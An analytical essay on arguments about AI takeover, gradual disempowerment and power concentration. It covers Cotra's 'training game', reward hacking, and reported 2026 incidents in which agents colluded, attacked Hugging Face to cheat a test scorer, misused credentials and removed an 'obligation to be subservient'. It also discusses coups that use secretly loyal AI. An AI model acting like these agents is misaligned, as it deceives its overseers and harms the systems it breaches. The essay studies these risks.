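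Much of the original doubt was about whether anyone would build such AI by 2070, and AI progress has since removed most of that doubt. Treating the first two premises as settled and keeping Carlsmith's estimates for the other four gives a probability of about 10%. Even that may be too low by his own reasoning, because his 40% for the third premise allowed for up to 50 years of work on alignment.

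### How ordinary training could produce unwanted aims

The third premise needs an explanation of how a company that wants a helpful system could end up with a dangerous one. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* offers an explanation that doesn't require malice or consciousness. Karnofsky uses "aim" in the sense that the chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate, by calculating which moves led there and making them.

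Developers train AI largely by trial and error, reinforcing behaviour that gets good results. Suppose a person grades a system's answers to 100 questions but is wrong about five of them. A system that always answers truthfully gets 95 good grades, while one that works out what the grader believes and says that gets 100. Training therefore favours the second system, although the grader wanted the first. If the grader were instead a panel of experts who were wrong about only one question, the truthful system would get 99 good grades, still one fewer than the other. Karnofsky compares this to an employer who tries to reward good work but can only reward what looks like good work.

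Simple systems have made this kind of mistake for years. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes a system that researchers rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It steered in circles to collect points and never won the race. Training can also go wrong even when the reward is correct. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

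Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, illustrates these problems with an imaginary company, Magma, that uses human feedback to train an AI system, Alex, on many kinds of tasks. While people control the rewards, Alex does best by appearing safe and helpful, which Cotra calls playing "the training game". Magma then releases many copies of Alex, which do research faster than people can follow. At that point Alex may do better by taking control of its rewards, or of whatever else it has come to aim for, and by stopping people from interfering. Magma could penalise a failed attempt, but this might only teach Alex to be more patient.

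Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not "by default", by which she means only that three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, this kind of training keeps working as systems grow, and companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She chose the first and third assumptions to make the problem clear, not because she believed them. Karnofsky similarly assumes that developers take no specific countermeasures.

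Carlsmith's 5% differs because it already allows for regulation, safety research and people learning from accidents. Someone could therefore agree with Cotra that takeover is likely by default and still think it unlikely to happen. Shah's optimism is harder to reconcile with her view because it relied on ordinary AI researchers fixing problems as they appeared. Cotra expects them to fix the faults that drive customers away, such as prejudiced speech or deleting a company's code, but she thinks a system without those faults could still take over when it got the chance.

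### Objections and the best replies

Katja Grace, who helped write the five-step argument at AI Impacts, has also criticized it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that a system can pursue a goal without doing whatever it takes to achieve it. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they may want the same from AI. A system could plan Walmart's business very well without ever considering whether to manipulate everyone's brain.

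Carlsmith's argument requires only a system that makes plans in pursuit of a flawed objective, not a single-minded one. To avoid seeking power, such a system would have to keep overlooking plans in which more power led to better results, despite understanding the world well enough to recognise them. He grants that training might produce this habit, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice, but he thinks it would be difficult to get right. Karnofsky adds that competing companies will keep pushing for more ambitious systems. Grace's objection seems right for most products, but it is weaker for the few systems that might run a large company or a research programme, where customers would pay for unexpected plans.

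Grace also doubts that AI would need to match human values exactly. People's values differ, and most people could accept a future shaped by someone else's values. AI can generate human faces that almost never lack a nose, so it might learn human values about as well, and its values might then fall within the normal human range.

This comparison is flawed because a system's aims are harder to check than a generated face, which anyone can inspect for mistakes. Developers mostly see how a system behaves, and a system with very strange aims could behave well during training because that served its aims. Grace accepts that if training accidentally produced a system that was only pretending, its values could be almost anything. Her objection therefore depends on how often training produces such systems, which developers can't determine from good behaviour alone.

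A newer criticism is that AI wouldn't necessarily seize power just because power is useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that Carlsmith and others need to show that many AI systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than they have defended. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Nor does misalignment alone imply that an AI would pursue power that far. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned and almost certainly harmless.

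Thorstad also thinks capable systems understand limits that people leave unstated. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Understanding a moral rule is different from following it when nobody can enforce it. Karnofsky agrees that scruples hold many people back, but he doubts that training would reliably produce them in AI, because it penalises only the power grabs that people notice. Cotra's Alex would have given Thorstad the same answer as GPT-4o. Thorstad's criticism is strong against confident conclusions, such as the philosopher Leonard Dung's argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who gave a 60% chance that AI power-seeking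 would stop short of disempowering everyone even if it caused a trillion dollars of damage.

Other critics expect AI systems to keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that systems trained in similar ways might share the same unwanted aims, or might find it easier to make deals with each other than with people. Fighting also brings losses, so misaligned systems might prefer to trade with people, at least while people had something to offer or could resist.

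Bales and colleagues suggest that both sides should pay more attention to the goals that real training is likely to produce. There was little evidence about those goals in 2021, but a good deal more by the end of 2026.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what happened during six days of work at OpenAI, and Cotra described the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attackers were among about 1,200 agents that had formed teams although they were supposed to work separately. The agents were taking a hacking test and had already found a way to get the answers. Most of the attackers were looking for information about the software that scored the test, so that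 it would accept their cheating.

Some agents risked failing their own task to help the group. This is some evidence against the idea that AI systems will keep each other in check, although these agents all came from one company and had similar tasks.

OpenAI then began publishing other cases. The first six under its new disclosure framework involved unreleased models, and the problems included hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In early October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said more cases would follow but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did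 not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One of its agents had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June.

Some of this was power-seeking in a narrow sense, since the agents gained access that their tasks were not meant to involve. But the Hugging Face agents used that access to get a better score. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that the two companies, which had similar incidents, largely blamed operational mistakes that left agents online and tasks so hard, or even impossible, that they drove the agents to "cheat". Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already proposed a similar explanation in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He speculated that current systems try to appear successful at whatever task they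 have, mostly through a jumble of habits that worked well in training.

Agents with a drive for control would try to keep their access after the task ended, or seek influence whatever their assignment. But Cotra writes that the Hugging Face agents made little effort to hide from human investigators or to plan for the long term.

Some cases fit this explanation less well than others. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that in one of the first six cases, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". A single act like this doesn't reveal a lasting aim, but it is closer to what Carlsmith feared than cheating on a test is. Agents also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the motivations of AI agents, told Insurance Journal for *OpenAI Report Says Its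 Network Was Hacked* (2026) that this suggested a deeper problem than cheating only on hacking tests would.

Cotra goes further, saying that the Hugging Face attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover when compared with the typical known case six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test so that it would pass. Another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Her comparison makes the speed of change alarming, but it measures progress towards takeover by scale, cooperation and ambition. Agents would still have to develop aims that outlast their tasks, and whether they will is in dispute.

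The incidents did weaken one of Cotra's assumptions. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety. According to a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. The pause was short, but companies in a fierce race did react to misbehaviour they could see. Cotra worries that later systems may misbehave in ways that are much harder to notice.

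### How this differs from a gradual handover

In the gradual story, people make the decisive moves and the AI systems do what their owners ask. Carlsmith and Cotra instead describe systems that act against their owners' wishes. In that case, the few dozen powerful people in Davidson's objection could lose control without choosing to give it up.

The speed would probably differ too. In the invented industry, the firms that kept human approval lost ground over decades. Alex's copies produce decades' worth of innovation in months, and they take over when they expect to succeed. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such rapid progress or on one dominant system. Years of ordinary delegation could come before a takeover, and an AI system that already ran a country's drones or power stations would have much less left to seize.

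Preventing a takeover mainly requires technical work to find out what aims training produces, limit what systems can access, and hold back those whose behaviour nobody can explain. This work would do little to stop a gradual handover, which can happen even with perfectly aligned AI. Preventing that requires agreements that reduce competitive pressure. Competition also makes the technical work harder. If safe training takes an extra year, a careful company may lose its customers to a rival that skips it, and people would then depend on the rival's system.

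## The case that a few people, and not AI, end up in control

The rival in that example would have owners, though, and if its system did what they wanted, they would get the profits. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, bases much of his criticism of gradual disempowerment on this point. He accepts that AI may do nearly all the work and make nearly all the decisions, but he argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI does what its owners want, income will go to the people who own capital, and authority will stay with the people who hold office. Most people could lose their influence this way while a few gained a great deal.

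In power concentration, control passes to a small group of people who own or direct AI systems. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, this would politically disempower almost all humans. Davidson and Kulveit disagree mainly about whether a few people would keep control or all humans would lose it.

Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment. He guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though he calls his notes very rough and gives no calculation for this estimate. Someone who put the chance of those dangers at 30% would put the chance of these scenarios at about 3%. He also thinks a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and can use AI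 to help them respond.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to solve alignment. In a reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit said that his own argument holds even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. It would fail only if "aligned" meant something much more ambitious, such as acting on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson answered that even with the modest kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

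### Who gets the income

Davidson agrees that people will lose their wages, but he asks why AI systems would end up with the money. If nobody pays the systems, all income goes to the owners of companies, land and machines, who are people. If companies do pay them, copies will be easy to make, so their pay will fall until it barely covers the cost of running them. If AI systems still earned a lot, governments could tax that income at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. He also doesn't see why competition would push people to give AI its own property, since an owner can let a system make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the money.

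Kulveit replied that ownership protects people less than it seems to. It is hard to own a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it, because the most valuable companies of the next decade may not exist yet. Property rights and taxes also depend on a state to enforce them. And people may have little say over money that others collect in their name. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs duties from about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in setting those duties and could spend the proceeds. The authority is still named after the monarch, but he no longer decides how the money is used.

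Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on it completely. One answer is that a worker who loses her savings still earns a wage, but someone who lives entirely on shares has no other income.

Duvenaud also gave Wiblin the historical example of English aristocrats. Before the industrial revolution, they owned the land, had the political connections and could see the new industries growing, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. This shows that owning nearly everything at the start doesn't guarantee a large share later. But the new wealth went to other people, such as factory owners, so the example supports Davidson at least as well as it supports Duvenaud.

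Duvenaud worries that people may not be able to keep their property. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land long after the machine economy has outgrown them. Land or energy eventually becomes scarce, and the government comes to see the family as "criminally decadent" because the same resources could run millions of artificial minds that it finds more deserving. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent share of the income.

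### Who shapes culture

Davidson expects AI to produce most of what people read and watch, but he thinks people will still decide what succeeds as long as they have the money. He expects that some will choose things that harm them, but that they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. He accepts that an ideology favouring human extinction could last longer than it would today, but he doubts many people would choose it.

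Kulveit objects that people's preferences come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of that culture can change what the customers want. His example is right-wing political debate on American Twitter, where people in India and Pakistan run influential anonymous accounts although they have almost no economic power. He thinks these accounts influence even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them.

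Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that make culture, so people will still shape those preferences. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI would take control, but it implies that the owners of the largest media systems would have power over everyone else.

Another commenter on Davidson's post gave the example of Voltaire, whom the court of Louis XVI read despite his hostile opinions because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. AI could make wit easy to produce, so groups that want people to stay in charge might need only 1% of the world's spending on content to make something as engaging as what the other 99% pays for. However, people would also have to come across that content, which depends on whoever controls the recommendation systems.

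### Who runs the state

Davidson finds the political argument convincing for ordinary citizens, but not for the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. He suggests that, as a last resort, these people could sit in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had won.

Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people run these institutions even now. He argues that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company is often closer to its servant, and he expects institutions to align their AI systems to their own interests. If the US government's systems served the state in general, officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. The same choice arises on a smaller scale at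 Samruk-Kazyna, where engineers could train SKAI to obey the directors or to advance the fund's interests even when the directors disagree.

Davidson asks why the people in office would let an AI system bypass them to serve the institution, when they could foresee this and change the system's goals. He adds that if the system did serve the state, it should pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people.

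Kulveit also compares future leaders to British monarchs, in whose name the government still acts. A commenter pointed out that monarchs fought to keep their power. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and James II tried again and was deposed. Later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen Louis XVI executed. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual loss of influence. But it also shows that formal authority can outlast real power by centuries, which supports Kulveit's narrower point.

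### Would honest AI advisers warn leaders in time?

Davidson thinks that if developers solve alignment, leaders will want to keep their power, so they will ask truthful AI advisers where their policies are heading. Only a few governments and companies would then have to reach an agreement. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone tempted to cheat would expect retaliation.

In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to find the exact point of disagreement. Kulveit and his co-authors might doubt that everyone would get an AI system that represented them, or they might think people would lose control even if everyone had one. Greenblatt suspected the latter, and one of the co-authors confirmed it but was not certain, saying it depended on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

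The co-author gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make threats they could not take back. A state with a weaker diplomat might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because it feared a trap.

The co-author's other example was a population of monkeys who have loyal human representatives and live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some people in the city care only about their own growth, and they earn more than the representatives, who have to look after the monkeys. The city keeps bidding for the forest or taxing it. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. The example shows how loyal help can fall short, but many of the people in the city work for themselves, whereas Davidson assumes that AI systems work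 for their owners. The analogy therefore fits best if some AI systems have become independent.

Leaders might also avoid honest advice. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper noted that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, but either didn't ask or didn't listen. Davidson tried to make this case himself, imagining that companies would sell AI that flatters its users, because honest systems make the companies look bad, and that governments would prefer AI that justifies their rivalry with other countries. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks that AI will have to be truthful about things people can check, that this honesty may well carry over to other subjects, and that the companies' own employees would want honest systems.

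Even leaders who listened might not be able to trust each other. In another attempt to defend the gradual story, Davidson describes a case where one country's AI can't confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting its training data and code. The other country refuses the inspection because the inspector might pass on its secrets.

This dispute is about whether everyone would ignore the advice or fail to act on it. Another commenter on the same paper applied Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption to people who do listen. With aligned AI, they could copy whatever strategy was working for others and so roughly keep their share of influence. If only 1% of people listened, humanity's influence over the future might fall a hundredfold, but not to zero. Those who kept their influence would be a small minority, which is much closer to power concentration than to control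 by AI.

### Would AI's share of capital keep growing?

An invented example shows what the economic dispute depends on. Suppose AI systems direct 10% of the world's capital without human supervision, and this capital grows 18% a year. People direct the other 90%, which grows 10% a year. After $t$ years, the AI-directed share is

$$s(t) = \frac{0.10 \times 1.18^t}{0.10 \times 1.18^t + 0.90 \times 1.10^t}.$$

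| Year | AI-directed share | Human-directed capital, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 times |
| 10 | 18% | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 31% | 6.7 times |
| 30 | 48% | 17 times |
| 40 | 65% | 45 times |

In the table, AI systems direct about 48% of all capital after 30 years, although the capital that people direct has grown seventeenfold. Kulveit could see this as relative disempowerment. Davidson could reply that the table doesn't show who owns the 48%. If people own that capital, receive its profits and can resume directing it, they have only delegated its management. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects many owners to make their systems fully autonomous because they will otherwise lose to owners who do. But AI itself would gain control only if the autonomous systems kept the profits or stopped their owners from withdrawing them.

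The reason for the gap between 10% and 18% therefore matters a great deal. If human supervision slows businesses down, owners can close the gap by supervising less. They can keep the profits, though they risk losing the ability to step back in. A one-off cost would also matter much less than a recurring one. Suppose people spent a third of their capital on making their AI systems trustworthy, and both groups then grew at the same rate. The AI-directed share would rise from 10% to about 14% and stay there. It would keep rising only if the cost recurred, for example because each new generation of AI needed expensive new checks.

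Differences in spending could produce the same gap even if everyone's investments did equally well. Someone with \$500,000 invested at 18% earns \$90,000 a year. If she spends \$40,000 of it, her capital grows only 10%. If a person with \$10 billion spends \$50 million a year, his capital still grows 17.5%. If both keep spending the same fraction of their wealth, he goes from 20,000 times as rich as she is to about 145,000 times as rich in 30 years. An AI system that owned its capital and spent nothing would grow its wealth faster than either of them, but only slightly faster than the billionaire. People with no capital would get only what others gave them.

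Misaligned AI could also cause the gap if it earned 18% on its owner's behalf but kept part of that for its own purposes. Davidson takes this possibility seriously. In his most detailed version of the gradual story, people have to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they produce, because anyone who refuses falls behind. He doubts that this situation would last, since people could put millions of AI researchers to work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. Those researchers would improve alignment further if they were already fairly well aligned. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would again be power-seeking AI.

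Taxes could reverse the trend. In the example, a 50% tax on the returns to AI-directed capital would cut its growth to 9%, just below that of human-directed capital. But a government would have to keep collecting the tax while rival countries offered lower rates.

Both sides expect a falling share of income to go to wages, so that trend would not settle the dispute. Davidson's view would gain support if companies whose owners can still dismiss their AI managers grew as fast as companies whose owners can't. It would also gain support if rival leaders received the same warning from their AI advisers and then made a deal that held. Kulveit's view would gain support if a clear majority of shareholders voted to change an AI-run company's direction and nothing changed, or if companies whose owners can't dismiss their AI managers kept growing faster after owners had every chance to close the gap.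 Court rulings that let AI systems own property no person could claim would be even stronger evidence for Kulveit's view. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects the barrier against AI rights to fail first.

### The intelligence curse

Power can concentrate even if nobody plans to seize it. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful institutions invest in ordinary people mainly because people produce taxes and profits or could threaten the institutions' hold on power. Silicon Valley companies, for example, do their engineers' laundry because they need the engineers and a competitor might hire them. If AI can do the engineers' work, the companies have no reason to employ them or provide such benefits.

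"The Intelligence Curse" takes its name from the resource curse, in which governments that depend on revenue from oil or minerals often neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments a stronger incentive to do the same. Oil runs out, and people still have to run the wells and the army, whereas AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too.

Drago and Laine think the common argument that people will always want human teachers, nurses or waiters leaves out who would pay them. They accept that parents may prefer a human teacher, but a government that no longer gains from an educated workforce has less reason to fund a school, and parents without jobs can't pay the teacher themselves.

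*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, adds that existing powers would become more entrenched. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. In the essay, capital includes factories and data centres as well as money. The essay focuses less on inequality between people than on how little reason society would have to care about people at all.

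This reasoning is close to Kulveit's, except that a group of people remains in charge in the early stages. Davidson finds it plausible for the same reason. Elites could let competition continue and keep their own positions while everyone else lost theirs. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar future in which AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats this as an unlikely extreme and thinks AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Because people must make many separate choices before the incentives have their full effect, voters may have years to change those incentives. It is also harder to say who should be stopped.

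### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a report on the subject, considers AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of major AI projects would be best placed to use such systems to seize power, even in established democracies. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials, but AI could do the work of both.

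The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, describes three ways a few people could take control. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give the systems a secret loyalty, so that they seemed to serve the government until the coup. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The minister who secretly sets SKAI's instructions has given it a secret loyalty, and the fund's directors would have no obvious way to find out.

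The interview's description puts the likelihood at about 10% over the next 30 years. This is a judgement about something that has never happened, and it depends heavily on how quickly armies and governments automate. If extreme power concentration is at least that likely, Davidson's factor of ten would imply a chance of 1% or more that everyone loses power even if alignment is solved, though he did not make the two guesses together.

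Slow concentration of power and a coup can also support each other. A president who has already replaced most of the army with machines for ordinary budget reasons needs far fewer accomplices for a coup. Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, warned in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi against focusing only on deliberate power grabs, because more gradual changes can also leave a small elite in control.

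An attempted coup could leave AI in control. According to a commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust the systems to carry out the takeover, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. Davidson's distinction between human and AI control would then describe only what the plotter intended.

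*Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong separate from the 80,000 Hours profile, treats a coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers and officials join if they expect others to join, and hold back if they expect the coup to fail. Democracies discourage coups through legitimacy, professional norms and many separate bodies that can block a decision. These safeguards all work because a plotter needs many people to cooperate. The essay suggests making AI systems follow the law even when their operators tell them not to, and requiring several people to authorise the most serious actions.

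## The case that existing institutions keep people in charge

Ordinary institutions can hold back AI much as they discourage coups. A hospital has to answer for its doctors' mistakes, an insurer can refuse to cover an untested machine, and a union can strike over a new contract. None of them needs to anticipate an AI takeover to do this, so people could stay in charge without any special plan if these obstacles are strong enough.

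Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while remaining tools. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's but decline to predict what comes after it, because nobody at the start of the industrial revolution could have predicted computers. Their view therefore conflicts less than it seems with that of Assadi, whose argument about competition is strongest for the distant future.

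### Why better AI may change institutions slowly

In his July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes four stages between a technical advance and its full effects. Researchers improve a model, companies build products with it, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations rearrange their work around them. He expects the last stage to take decades. Factory owners first tried to replace the central steam engine with electric power and leave everything else alone, which did not work. They took about 40 years to learn to send power wherever they needed it and to lay out the factory as an assembly line. These changes also required new labour laws and different ways of hiring and training workers.

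People can intervene at each stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of doctors. Many use AI for jobs such as transcribing notes, but malpractice lawsuits, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage them from leaving treatment decisions to a chatbot, even though none of these was designed to stop AI from taking control.

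Unreliable AI also slows the handover. One agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of its tasks, while another might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company can safely automate the tasks that the first agent always gets right. The second agent is much less useful because it would have less than a 3% chance of completing ten tasks in a row without a mistake. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, work without supervision or handle high-stakes tasks, but not all three at once. That would rule out letting SKAI run the fund alone, though only until its successors become more reliable.

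Narayanan expects people to work more and more like crane operators, who leave the lifting to the machine but decide where the load goes. The comparison fits best when people can check the machine's work, as a crane operator does by watching the load. A director who approves a 30-year investment plan she can't evaluate has less control, even though her job title is the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could win control by outwitting people. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, the manipulation step in Grace, Young and Hart's argument fails. The case for gradual disempowerment would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on that step.

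Slow adoption is also compatible with gradual disempowerment. In the invented industry, firms that required human approval took 20 years to fall from half the market to 14%, which is about as slow as anything Narayanan predicts. Slow adoption gives people time to change course, but his argument depends on them using it, as he admits. In the keynote he says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people would be "already dystopian", whether or not the AI was aligned. He thinks people can prevent it, but only through hard political work.

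### How the argument has fared since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor now ask more of institutions than the word "normal" suggests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They also want resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will have to take harsher and less effective measures later, such as trying to stop powerful AI from spreading.

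Their biggest exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 they wrote that this would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In September 2026 Narayanan argued that even if AI could do every task that people know how to specify, people would still do the hard-to-define work between the tasks. He called this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. If AI built its own successors without people, the bottleneck would be gone, so he suggested that governments regulate that process directly. OpenAI had just written, similarly, that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe.

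Such a rule would be a deliberate measure to keep people in control, and "by default" means that no one takes such measures. The rule would also have to withstand competition. The bottleneck protects human control because people take time to understand what is happening, and a rival company can gain by not taking that time.

Later results have weakened some of Narayanan's technical arguments. In July he said that AI seemed nowhere near the creative leaps behind great scientific discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. By December AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Computers and experts can check a proof, so this still fits his view that AI does best where success is easy to verify. He has better evidence on open-ended research problems, where Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers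 written by leading AI agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even from fast progress. Their view is therefore hard to test with benchmarks. A better test is whether organisations begin to hand high-stakes decisions to AI soon after it becomes good enough to make them.

Legal authority, as well as ability, keeps people in their positions. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to ability, and argues that companies could pay people to let them record any job that AI can't yet do, then train the next model on the recordings. AI could even learn to manage other AI systems this way, which would leave no human bottleneck. But a judge decides cases because the law gives her the authority, and an AI system that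 wrote better judgments would still need a legislature to change the law before it could take her place. She could, however, keep that authority and sign whatever the system drafted.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another blogger, oliviahelens, grants that jobs may change slowly but disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The attack on Hugging Face supports this objection, because OpenAI's agents were still taking a test when they attacked. Several of OpenAI's other incidents also involved unreleased models. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide places the risks of AI at deployment, after those slow stages, but slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against an accident inside a laboratory.

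### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios treat the public too much like onlookers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedbacks that make things worse and leave out those that counteract them. For example, the more jobs AI takes, the more reason people have to organise against it.

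Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise than it was for weavers.

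People also react to what they believe, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a healthy bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Likewise, voters who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the cause. Jedlička calls an extreme case of this a "social singularity," in which so many people expect superhuman AI that their reaction redirects its development, perhaps before anyone has built it.

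He also expects AI to spread unevenly. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls both the economy and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global, permanent disempowerment, so it would have to happen under all of these systems. A country that kept people in charge could also show voters elsewhere that they had a choice. Duvenaud would probably reply that such a country could fall behind economically and militarily, giving others little reason to copy it.

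Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider taxes, voters and protest as checks, but they expect all three to weaken as institutions need people less. They say less about what people might do in the early years, while employers and armies still depend on them.

Resistance also has to outlast the competition it opposes. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breakers' revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. In the invented industry, suppose protesters win a law that makes every firm require human approval, but a new government repeals it five years later. After 20 years, the firms that kept approval throughout would have about 20% of the market instead of 14%, and they would fall to 14% five years after that. Suppose instead that the protesters win only a liability rule, but it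 is permanent and cuts the other firms' growth from 15% to 6% a year. Firms with human approval would then still have 45% of the market after 20 years, so the permanent liability rule would protect their share much better than the temporary approval law.

How early people organise may matter as much as how angry they are. They are likely to get angrier as AI takes over more work, but strikes do less harm to employers who need fewer workers. Jedlička's argument is therefore strongest if people turn early protests into lasting rules.

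### What the state laws require

Three American states have already passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes all three, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits in Illinois.

| Law | Takes effect | What it requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
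| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

New York's law applies to developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is \$1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest of these developers, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines.

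Because of these laws, at least the companies that build the most powerful models are now subject to deliberate AI policy. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, if it causes enough death or damage, which addresses some of what Carlsmith and Cotra fear.

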